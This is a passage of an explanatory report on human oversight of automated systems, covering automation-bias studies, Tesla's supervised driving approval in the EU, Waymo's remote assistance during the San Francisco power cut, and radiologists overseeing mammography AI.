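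The evidence for training is weaker. Sterz and colleagues report that training overseers and showing them how confident the system is have each helped in some studies, but not consistently. That is a little more hopeful than Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about automation bias. The difference may lie in what people learn, since practice on a particular system's typical mistakes teaches them what to look for in a way that a general warning doesn't.

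Job design addresses boredom and motivation more directly. In the marking workshops mentioned earlier, Faas and colleagues found that participants were happier when they used their knowledge of the AI's weaknesses to look for undeserved marks, or concentrated on borderline answers, than when they tried to check everything. They also wanted to discuss the work with other overseers. The researchers combined these findings with a psychological model of good work to derive 12 considerations for designing an overseer's screen. The model holds that a job should be stimulating, let people master it and act with some freedom, connect them to others, and make tolerable demands.

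The ideas are sensible, but the workshops involved four small groups and did not test whether the new designs helped anyone catch more errors. People using a more enjoyable way of checking could even catch fewer errors, because reviewers who concentrate on borderline answers will miss an obvious blunder in an answer the AI marked as certain.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, starts from Green's doubts about overseers but looks for the solution in the institutions around them. Laux's 2023 article on institutionalised distrust proposes that organisations treat AI overseers as democracies treat officials. Democracies do not assume that officials are wise or honest, so they make them give reasons, limit their powers and let others review what they do. A recruiter, for example, might have to explain to a colleague with no stake in the answer why they accepted or rejected the software's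 advice. Laux also distinguishes between people who make a decision themselves and people who correct one afterwards, because the two jobs go wrong in different ways.

The experiments support Laux's premise that overseers are fallible, but they have not tested the remedy. The Joint Research Centre's team reached a similar position. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, recommends clear rules on overriding the AI, continuous monitoring of results, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. These measures would have given the professionals the feedback they lacked, but the researchers did not test them. Adding reviewers would not be enough by itself if teams share their members' automation bias.

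### Whether a fallible check is better than none

A simpler reply to Green is that an imperfect overseer still catches some errors. If a brake monitor misses ten worn brakes and a technician finds three of them, three lifts are safer. People may also want a human involved for reasons unrelated to error rates. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, counts accountability and empathy among the kinds of fairness it connects with human oversight. A rejected applicant, for example, may want to explain a gap in their CV to someone who can understand it.

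The reply is generally wrong, though, because overseers can also make good decisions worse. The bankers with the fair model got back about 107 units, when following its recommendations would have returned 115. Bankers probably did reduce the harm from the generic model by ignoring so much of its biased advice, but this is a weak safeguard because they ignored the fair model just as often.

The reply also depends on what "none" means. For a brake monitor already running in 400 lifts, it means the same monitor with nobody checking it, and a fallible technician is worth having if false alarms do little harm. For a system nobody has bought yet, it may mean a better system or the old manual procedure. Green complains that the promise of a human check makes buyers stop looking for either.

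## Tesla's supervised driving system in Europe

Most participants in those experiments oversaw an AI system for a single session. A Tesla owner who uses the company's assisted driving system oversees one on every trip, perhaps for years, and a missed error can kill someone. The system steers, brakes and accelerates by itself, but it is safe only if the driver keeps watching the road. Tesla called it Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised, until autumn 2026, when it renamed the European version Tesla Assisted Driving. By early December about a dozen EU countries allowed it, and EU governments were due to vote on 15 December on allowing it in all 27.

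### The SAE levels

The engineering standard SAE J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, according to how the car and the person divide the work.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or acts for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road throughout and steps in whenever necessary |
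| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and deals with its own failures | Nothing, while those conditions last |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance, and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. The difference is whether the person has to watch the road, not how much the software can do. A Level 2 system might cross a whole city, including roundabouts and traffic lights, while the driver still has to watch the road. A Level 3 system might work only in motorway traffic jams, but the driver can read a book while it is on.

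Level 2 also covers very different kinds of oversight. A car that changes lanes only when the driver presses the indicator stalk can be Level 2, and so can one that decides to change lanes by itself. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, reports in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the more capable systems are nicknamed "Level 2++", which is not an official level.

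Tesla's system is Level 2, according to *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* from heise online. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which was the first in Europe to approve the system, says that a car with it "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible.

### What the driver still has to do

Drivers can take their hands off the wheel, as long as they are ready to take it back immediately. RDW mentions BMW and Ford systems already approved for hands-off driving on motorways. Tesla's system goes further by combining hands-off driving with manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, including in towns and on country roads.

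The driver is on the loop, in the terms used earlier, and has to notice the software's mistakes in time to correct them. If the car starts drifting towards the oncoming lane at one metre a second, with a metre and a half to spare, the driver has 1.5 seconds to notice the drift, realise that the software won't correct it and turn the wheel. A driver whose hands are in their lap also has to reach for the wheel in that time.

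Ordinary drivers also face emergencies, but they usually know what they are about to do. A driver supervising the software has to judge whether it has detected a cyclist ahead and will slow down a little late, or hasn't detected the cyclist at all. The two cases can look the same to the driver until it is nearly too late to brake.

### How the car monitors the driver

Since so much depends on the driver's attention, the car checks it continuously. The process has several steps:

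- **Before the first trip.** Drivers in Europe must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch the system on, according to Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*.
- **While driving.** Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are available. Tesla describes a cabin camera above the rear-view mirror, whose images the car processes on board.
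- **When attention lapses.** The car gives various signals, and the driver has to show that they are paying attention again.
- **When lapses continue.** The driver temporarily loses access to the system. With Autosteer, an older Tesla function, a driver who keeps ignoring warnings is locked out for the rest of the trip.

Tesla tightened these checks in autumn 2026. Warnings now come earlier, and drivers must hold the wheel when driving faster than 130 km/h, according to Jakobi's German news report *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

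*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the common rules for such systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems". They help with driving but leave the driver in charge. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) oversees the regulation, and the EU applies it. It covers how a car detects that the driver has disengaged, when it must ask for hands on the wheel, who may start a manoeuvre and how the system recognises conditions it can't handle. Carmakers must also report on how their systems perform after sale.

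In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a wider version of these rules that lets cars start some manoeuvres by themselves. A further proposal from April, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let cars operate without prompting drivers to put their hands on the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. Tesla's system appears to go beyond what even the wider rules allow, as ETSC notes in its letter to the European Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026).

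Camera monitoring can detect where drivers are looking, but not whether they are thinking about the road. ETSC asked RDW how the car responds to a driver who is holding a phone, whether one free hand is enough, and how much hands-off driving slows people's reactions. It also asked for public evidence that the monitoring works. In June, RDW described the monitoring as "continuous and strict" but gave none of these details.

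### From a Dutch approval to a European vote

Because Tesla's system doesn't fully comply with Regulation 171, RDW used an exemption in Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, Regulation (EU) 2018/858. The exemption lets a national authority provisionally approve new technology that the existing rules don't allow, if it is equally safe. The approval is valid only in that authority's country at first, but other member states can accept it.

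RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of testing. Four days later, a Tesla policy manager was lobbying Swedish officials, who had not yet reviewed any documentation, according to emails described in ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. Lithuania was the first country to accept the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia. By mid-September the system was legal in six countries, and Popa reports that the five that followed the Netherlands had done no testing of their own.

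The main obstacle to wider approval was speeding. Drivers could set the car to exceed the limit by up to 50%, which meant 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Sweden and France were among the countries with concerns. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport ministry also considered the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading. In September, the ministry and Tesla agreed on a maximum of 10% above the limit.

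On 3 November, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the margin by which the car can exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The margin also resets to zero whenever the car starts, so a driver has to choose to speed on each trip. In a 50 km/h zone, the car can now do at most 55 km/h. A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so at the highest setting the car now has 1.21 times the energy it would have at the limit, down from 2.25 times. The lower speed also gives the driver more time to catch an error.

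The vote had not taken place by 5 December. It had been postponed from October to December, and on 25 November the Commission said the meeting would be on 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). According to Jakobi, a Commission letter indicated that everyone involved still thought further technical changes were necessary. But France, which had initially planned to oppose the system, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

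Approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The six countries that allowed the system in mid-September had about 42 million people, less than a tenth of the EU's population. France and Germany together have about a third, so if both had voted against, nearly every other country would have had to vote in favour.

If the vote succeeds, Tesla can offer the system throughout the EU. If it fails, the existing national approvals, including the Dutch one, expire after six months. ETSC points out that the vote also matters to other carmakers, because under Article 40 of the same law an authorisation would oblige the Commission to start adapting the general rules, in this case by proposing changes to Regulation 171. ETSC objects to making such a large policy decision in a committee that meets in private, and wants public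 discussions first.

### RDW's tests and Tesla's figures

The best evidence for the system is RDW's own work. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It compared test vehicles using the system with recent Teslas that didn't have it, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

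Comparing Teslas with Teslas is sensible because it avoids crediting the software with the benefits of a new car. But the people driving the test vehicles probably paid more attention than an owner would after commuting with the system many times. Outsiders can't check this or much else, because the assessment is confidential. RDW says manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it, and Popa reports that Tesla asked for confidentiality in 2024.

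RDW's conclusion also became more modest. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but by June it called it only "at least as safe". Neither statement establishes that the system is safer than an attentive person driving without it. ETSC argues that this is the relevant comparison, since EU law already requires new cars to have automatic emergency braking and emergency lane keeping. It cites American research from 2024 that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

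RDW also reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". This is reassuring about frequent, obvious failures but provides little evidence about deaths. Suppose ordinary drivers have one fatal crash every 200 million kilometres, which is roughly plausible for a country with safe roads. They would then average 0.12 fatal crashes over 24 million kilometres. Even a system three times as dangerous would have about a 70% chance of causing no fatal crashes over that distance.

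The distance also averages only 600 kilometres per car, so drivers would have had little time to become complacent, and RDW doesn't say how much of it they covered with the system switched on. TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reports that by late November RDW still had not needed to intervene over a relevant incident. That is better evidence because it covers more than seven months, although RDW's explanation of the approval doesn't define "relevant".

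Tesla's own safety statistics are weaker evidence. The company gave self-published figures to RDW and Swedish regulators while seeking approval. *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters asked about the figures were critical. *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (NL Times, 2026) reports that independent researchers regarded them as misleading marketing. In October, experts who examined Tesla's methods for Reuters said the company's study provided no evidence for its claim that the system saves lives.

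An invented example shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. Suppose there are 0.5 crashes per million kilometres on motorways and 2 in towns, and that a driving system changes neither rate. If owners do 90% of their driving with the system on motorways, they will have 0.65 crashes per million kilometres with it on. If cars in general do 40% of their driving on motorways, they will have 1.4. The system will appear to prevent more than half of all crashes even though it has no effect. A fair comparison has to use similar roads, cars and drivers.

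The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, accepted that people could doubt Tesla's claim but said the claim had played no part in RDW's assessment, according to Nieuws.nl's *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen* (2026). He refused to reopen the approval. RDW also denied that Tesla had misled it. If Karremans and RDW are right, the criticism damages Tesla's credibility more than it damages the approval, but the approval then depends almost entirely on a file the public can't read.

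Even a perfect crash statistic would measure how well the software and its drivers perform together, and the drivers may be preventing many crashes. A good record with attentive drivers therefore doesn't show that the system would be safe with inattentive ones.

### What happened in the United States

American drivers have used Tesla's system for longer, and the evidence from the United States is more worrying. The federal vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, has two investigations open. One concerns cars that ran red lights or broke other traffic laws. The other concerns whether the system fails to detect, or fails to warn the driver, when glare or something else impairs its cameras. These are investigations rather than findings, but the second is especially relevant to oversight because a driver may not realise that the cameras are impaired.

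On 31 March 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that drivers' overreliance on assisted driving had contributed to two deadly crashes. ETSC (2026) quoted this finding in a letter to transport ministers, along with the board's view that such systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements". The finding concerned assisted driving systems in general, so it is evidence of how people behave when using them, not of a defect in Tesla's software.

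RDW replies that the American and European versions are not comparable, because they use different software and European cars must meet stricter requirements before sale. This is a fair answer to complaints about particular software faults but a weak one to evidence about overreliance, since Dutch drivers presumably get bored in much the same way as American ones. The same reasoning would also make any safety figures that Tesla collected on American roads equally hard to apply in Europe.

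NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla drivers asleep or otherwise distracted, 17 of them posted in 2026. It also found 13 citations issued to drivers in California. One owner who sleeps while the system is running told NBC News, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away". Some owners fool the monitoring with sunglasses, doll heads or photographs of themselves placed in front of the camera.

These videos suggest that drivers could defeat the American monitoring with things they had at home. The videos can't show how common the behaviour is, because nobody knows how many hours of attentive driving went unfilmed, and some people may have staged theirs for attention. US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi has asked the transportation secretary whether the camera works when a driver wears sunglasses or covers the lens. He also objected to a message encouraging drowsy drivers to "stay focused with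 FSD", which could lead tired people to use the system when they should stop and rest.

Two Tesla drivers died in October 2025 when other vehicles hit their cars, which had stopped on US motorways. In Florida, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane at about 9.25 pm, and a lorry knocked it into another lorry. In Arizona, another 2020 Model 3 stopped shortly after 3 am, and a pickup truck hit it from behind. According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), the company's reports to NHTSA confirm that a driver assistance system was engaged in both cars.

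The public can't tell from the reports why the cars stopped, because Tesla blacked out each crash description and the software version as confidential business information. The software may have braked for something that wasn't there, or the cars may have halted because the drivers had stopped responding. In the second case, a measure meant to protect an inattentive driver would have left them stopped in a live lane, which is clearly not a safe state. Either way, the crashes are weak evidence about the European system, which runs only on Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computers, but they do show why investigators need access to the data.

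Europe may be less able than the United States to learn from such crashes. ETSC points out that Europe has no equivalent of the two American agencies, and no independent body that examines these systems in use across the continent. RDW monitors the Dutch cars and has made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly. But RDW also approved the system, so it is partly checking its own decision.

### The driver as overseer

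Sterz and colleagues' four conditions help to identify where this arrangement is strong and where it is weak.

Drivers have plenty of causal power. The brake and steering wheel work at all times, and drivers can use them without a manager's permission. The main limit is how little time they may have to act, as with the car that drifts towards oncoming traffic.

Drivers' epistemic access is mixed. They can see the road directly, which is a great advantage over a clerk who sees only a score, but they can't see what the software has failed to detect or what it will do next. A driver dazzled by low sun can guess that the cameras may be affected too, but needs the car to warn them if the glare has actually made the cameras unreliable.

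Self-control is the weakest condition. Normal driving requires constant small corrections, which help the driver stay alert, while a supervising driver may do nothing useful for hours. Parasuraman and Manzey's research suggests that warnings and experience won't solve this. Monitoring probably helps, since it reacts when an individual driver's attention lapses, but it can only make people look at the road.

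Most drivers have fitting intentions, in that they don't want to crash. But many also want to answer a message, arrive sooner or rest their eyes, and a system that seems reliable makes each of these feel less risky. The lock-out gives drivers a reason to stay attentive, though it also gives a few a reason to try to fool the monitoring with a doll's head. Pedestrians and cyclists bear much of the risk in towns but have no say in how the system is used.

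So the driver can nearly always intervene but may not notice in time that they should. Better brakes or a clearer legal duty to pay attention wouldn't change that. Limiting speed and keeping hands on the wheel help, because they give an inattentive driver slightly more time to recover. Requiring hands on the wheel in towns as well would help more, but it would make the product much less attractive.

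### Vehicle law instead of Article 14

The AI Act's human oversight rule, Article 14, doesn't apply directly to Tesla's system because the laws on cars are in Section B. In practice, RDW, the Commission and the member states decide how much oversight is enough under the vehicle approval law and Regulation 171.

Vehicle law is in some ways stricter than the AI Act. Article 14 of the Act calls for awareness of automation bias, while vehicle law requires the car to check continuously whether its driver is paying attention. This requirement covers both private and professional drivers, so it avoids the gap that the AI Act leaves for private users. An independent authority must also approve the system before sale, whereas the AI Act lets some makers of high-risk products assess their own products.

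Vehicle law is less clear about what oversight has to achieve. Article 39 requires safety equivalent to that of the existing rules, but doesn't specify how many of the software's errors an ordinary driver must be able to catch. Article 14 of the AI Act wouldn't have specified a number either. Governments have instead negotiated over things that are easy to measure, such as a 10% speed margin and a 130 km/h threshold.

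RDW could get better evidence without waiting for new legislation. The cars already detect when a driver looks away, so Tesla's monthly reports could include how often the monitoring warns drivers, how quickly they respond, and whether both figures get worse after six months of use. If RDW published those figures, other governments could judge whether owners are still watching the road.

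## Driverless taxis and their remote staff

A Tesla owner in Europe has to watch the road, but driverless taxis are Level 4, so nobody inside is responsible for supervising the car and passengers can sleep. The people who come closest to overseeing it work at screens in an office, sometimes on another continent.

Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo, an American company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It had 4,488 driverless vehicles by November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

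### Advice and control

If a driverless taxi's software can't tell whether a road is closed, the car sends pictures and a question to a remote worker, who picks an answer. If something blocks the lane, the worker may suggest a path around it. Both are examples of remote assistance, in which the worker only advises. The software keeps steering and braking, and can reject the advice. In remote driving, the worker steers and brakes the car from a distance.

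Several companies described the role of their remote staff in letters to the US senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, allows its remote staff only to give advice. Tesla's remote staff may drive a robotaxi as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool for remotely moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but when it wrote, it had used the tool only in training.

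Network delay is the main reason for such low speeds. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A remote driver would face the delay twice, because the pictures have to reach the centre and the command has to travel back. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car travels about 7 metres at 50 km/h, or just over 2 metres at 16 km/h, not counting the driver's reaction time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

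Delay matters less when remote staff give advice, because the software keeps responding to traffic while it waits. But the software can't always detect wrong advice, since it may have requested help because its own assessment was uncertain.

In January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop signs out. The car sent a remote agent a query asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

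The agent had no control over the steering or brakes, but the agent's answer apparently determined what the car did, and it turned a correct decision into a wrong one. Markey's office asks whether delay or the lack of an American driving licence played a part, since about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Delay seems unlikely because the car and the bus were both standing still, and the lack of a licence seems unlikely because this agent worked in Michigan.

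### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes the car sends a request to a remote agent to confirm that it should go, and waits for the reply before moving.

This worked for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) told California's regulators that at about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5.55 pm.

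The requests piled up because hundreds of cars met the same problem at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was young, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day, so the software could often handle them, but the checks had become a bottleneck as the fleet grew.

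Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops were due to ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA also mentions over 1,500 stalled taxis, apparently confusing stops with cars.

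The city describes more serious problems than Waymo does. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. A stopped taxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because the suspension prevented new rides but didn't move the cars that were already stuck.

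Waymo's hotline had failed before, although the company described the situation as a novel challenge. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor texted. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. That seems right, since the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do in situations their software could not resolve, and the company had too few people to respond.

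### How many people a fleet needs

The number of remote staff a fleet keeps busy is

*cars* × *questions per car per hour* × *hours per question*

Suppose a thousand driverless taxis each send remote staff one question an hour, and each question takes 30 seconds to handle. That would keep about 8 people busy. If a power cut made each car send a question every five minutes, handling them would take 100 people.

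With 12 people on duty, which is plenty for a normal day, the company could answer 24 questions a minute. If each car can drive for five minutes after an answer and must then stop and ask again, the queue grows until each car is stopped for about 37 minutes between drives, and about 880 of the thousand cars are stationary at any moment. Real cars would do better, because Waymo's software resolves most of its questions before an agent replies. Remote driving would do worse if each rescue took five minutes, because 12 people could then move only 144 cars an hour.

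Waymo told the Senate in February 2026 that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 per agent. This is only a rough guide, because some cars are always parked and some agents handle only certain tasks. Waymo treats the exact ratio as confidential and declined to give it to San Francisco's supervisors in March. If the number of agents on duty hasn't changed since February, November's larger fleet would have about 64 vehicles per agent, but Waymo may have hired more agents.

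The ratio of agents to cars is also hard to judge without knowing how often the cars need help. If every answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents could give each of 3,000 cars one answer about every 21 minutes, which might be more than enough or far too little. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their staff intervene, and all seven refused to say.

A company can prepare for a surge in questions from its cars by hiring more people, running fewer cars or reducing the number of questions. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it makes fewer cars available when its remote staff are overloaded. Waymo mainly reduced the questions. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, so its cars there need less confirmation at dark traffic lights. It also set up an alert for sudden rises in confirmation requests, and told the city's supervisors that it had given hotline staff more training.

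Waymo therefore responded to a failure of human oversight by having people check less. This is sensible for dark traffic lights, because its cars had already crossed many of them. But in an earthquake or a phone network failure, the cars could send remote staff different questions or be unable to reach them. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in Insurance Journal (2025) that the federal government should regulate remote operations and ensure that companies have backup staff.

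California has since regulated some of the results. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces that companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. The state can also limit the size of a company's fleet. Response times are probably a better target than a fixed staffing ratio, because a company whose cars need remote help less often needs fewer staff. But response times need to be tested under heavy demand, since a hotline that works on an ordinary day may still fail in a blackout.

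The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state's other regulator, approved a larger service area for Waymo in August 2026 after asking how the company protects riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected to the expansion, citing the power cut. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the objection as outside the scope of the review, partly because the DMV is responsible for road safety.

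### Technical supervision in Germany and EU approval

German law defines a role for the remote overseer. A law that took effect in July 2021 allows driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas but requires a natural person to exercise "technical supervision" so that someone can intervene in an emergency, according to *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*, a newsletter from the law firm Luther.

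Under the German Road Traffic Act, the supervisor must be able to switch off the driving system at any time and to approve manoeuvres that the car proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch each car continuously. If, for example, a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car could pass it only by crossing a solid line, the car must stop, propose the manoeuvre and send enough data for the supervisor to judge it. Even if the supervisor approves, the car must not carry out the manoeuvre if it would endanger people. The supervisor must also contact the passengers when a car stops because it can't continue.

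The car must be able to reach a safe state, called a "minimal-risk condition", by itself, even when it loses its connection to the supervisor. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, defined this as the car being stopped in the safest place possible, whether the car or the supervisor initiated the stop.

EU approval rules follow a similar approach. Because cars are in Section B, the requirements come from Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 on automated driving systems, not directly from the AI Act. The system has to recognise when it can't continue and bring the car to a minimal-risk condition without human help. A company may use a "remote intervention operator", but that person may not drive the car. The EU introduced these approvals for small series of up to 1,500 cars of one type a year, and a 2026 Bundestag research paper still discusses them as small-series approvals.

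This approach is sound for a single car, because the car's safety doesn't depend on a quick reply from a person who may be busy. It works less well when many cars stop at once. A hundred taxis could each choose the safest available place to stop and together block the route to a hospital. The German Act doesn't limit how many vehicles one person may supervise, so a German fleet could also have San Francisco's staffing problem.

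### Overseeing one trip or the whole fleet

Remote assistance barely counts as oversight of a single trip. Waymo says its agents do not continuously monitor vehicles and that it does not expect them to identify when a car needs help. They see a problem only if the software sends them a request. If the software makes a mistake with high confidence, it sends no request and nobody has a chance to correct it. What Sterz and colleagues call the agents' epistemic access therefore depends on whether the software detects its own uncertainty.

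Waymo measures its remote agents on speed as well as accuracy. A car waiting in traffic needs a fast reply, but an agent judging a school bus from a few pictures might need longer. The agents are more useful after something has gone wrong. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, the software braked, and a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries.

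Oversight of the whole fleet can be more meaningful than oversight of a single car, because the people in charge can see patterns and change every car at once. The decision to suspend service in San Francisco applied to the whole local fleet, although it came almost an hour after the requests surged. According to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. An agent who handles one car's request at a time can't plan that order.

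Regulators can also act on the whole fleet. California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways after incidents at roadworks, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (17 November 2026). Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled its taxis for a software update. The recall covered all 4,488 vehicles and concerned closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. Like any review after the fact, such action comes too late to protect the passenger whose car makes the first mistake.

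### What the crash data show

Waymo's safety record is the best argument for accepting such thin oversight of each trip. The company told the Senate that, over its first 127 million driverless miles (204 million kilometres), its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This is Waymo's own figure, but comparing the same areas avoids one of the main flaws in Tesla's statistics. Waymo also publishes descriptions of its crashes, whereas Tesla redacts its own.

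The distance is still too short to compare death rates reliably. The US has about 1.25 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary driving would cause only one or two deaths over 127 million miles. Serious injuries are more common, so they provide better evidence.

The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives crash totals for all companies that report to the federal regulator. Since 2021, these companies have reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. They reported 927 crashes of all kinds in the 12 months before June 2026. These totals are not enough to judge whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers, because they omit the distance driven and include crashes that other drivers caused. Of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to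 2022, 58% were rear-end collisions.

Together, the figures suggest that Waymo's cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers would on the same streets. Like Tesla's figures, they can't show how much the people supporting the software contribute to safety. They also leave out harm that doesn't involve a crash, such as an ambulance losing 40 minutes behind a stationary taxi. A CNN investigation, summarised in Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026), found that the taxis may reduce many of the risks of human driving but also disrupt emergency services.

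California now requires companies to report immobilised cars and whether they blocked an emergency vehicle. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. Under that definition, more than 1,500 of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco would have gone unreported.

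## AI in medical devices

Waymo's remote staff see a problem only when a car sends them a request. Similarly, some chest X-ray software reports the images it classes as clearly normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Other medical AI only advises the doctor, while some insulin pumps treat the patient directly by choosing the dose.

### Who oversees the AI

| Arrangement | Who oversees | What they can see | How long they have |
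|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises a doctor who reads a scan | The doctor | The scan, the AI's marks or score, often earlier scans | A minute or so per scan in mass screening, but days before the patient gets a result |
| AI issues the result without a doctor | A camera operator on the day, and an auditor later, if the clinic has one | The operator sees the result and any warning about picture quality, while the auditor sees many images and what happened to the patients | Seconds for the operator, weeks or months for the auditor |
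| A pump doses insulin by itself | The patient or a parent | Glucose readings, doses and alarms | Minutes to a few hours, including at night |

In diabetic eye screening, a nurse or assistant photographs the back of each eye, and the software checks for damage to the retina and recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year. The operator can retake a blurred picture but usually can't tell whether the result is right. The eye clinic may therefore have nobody in the loop on the day of the test, as the doctor with the scan is, or on the loop, as the patient with the pump is.

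### Wrong advice to radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how wrong advice from an AI system affects the doctor overseeing it. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

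| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This group had only five people, so its figure is the least certain. The radiologists followed their AI closely, unlike the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who mostly ignored theirs.

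The experiment measured what happens when the AI is wrong, and its AI was set up to err far more often than a product on sale should. If real software errs rarely, doctors who follow it may still do better overall. The best evidence for this is the Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the riskiest images and one read the rest, which cut the number of readings by 44%.

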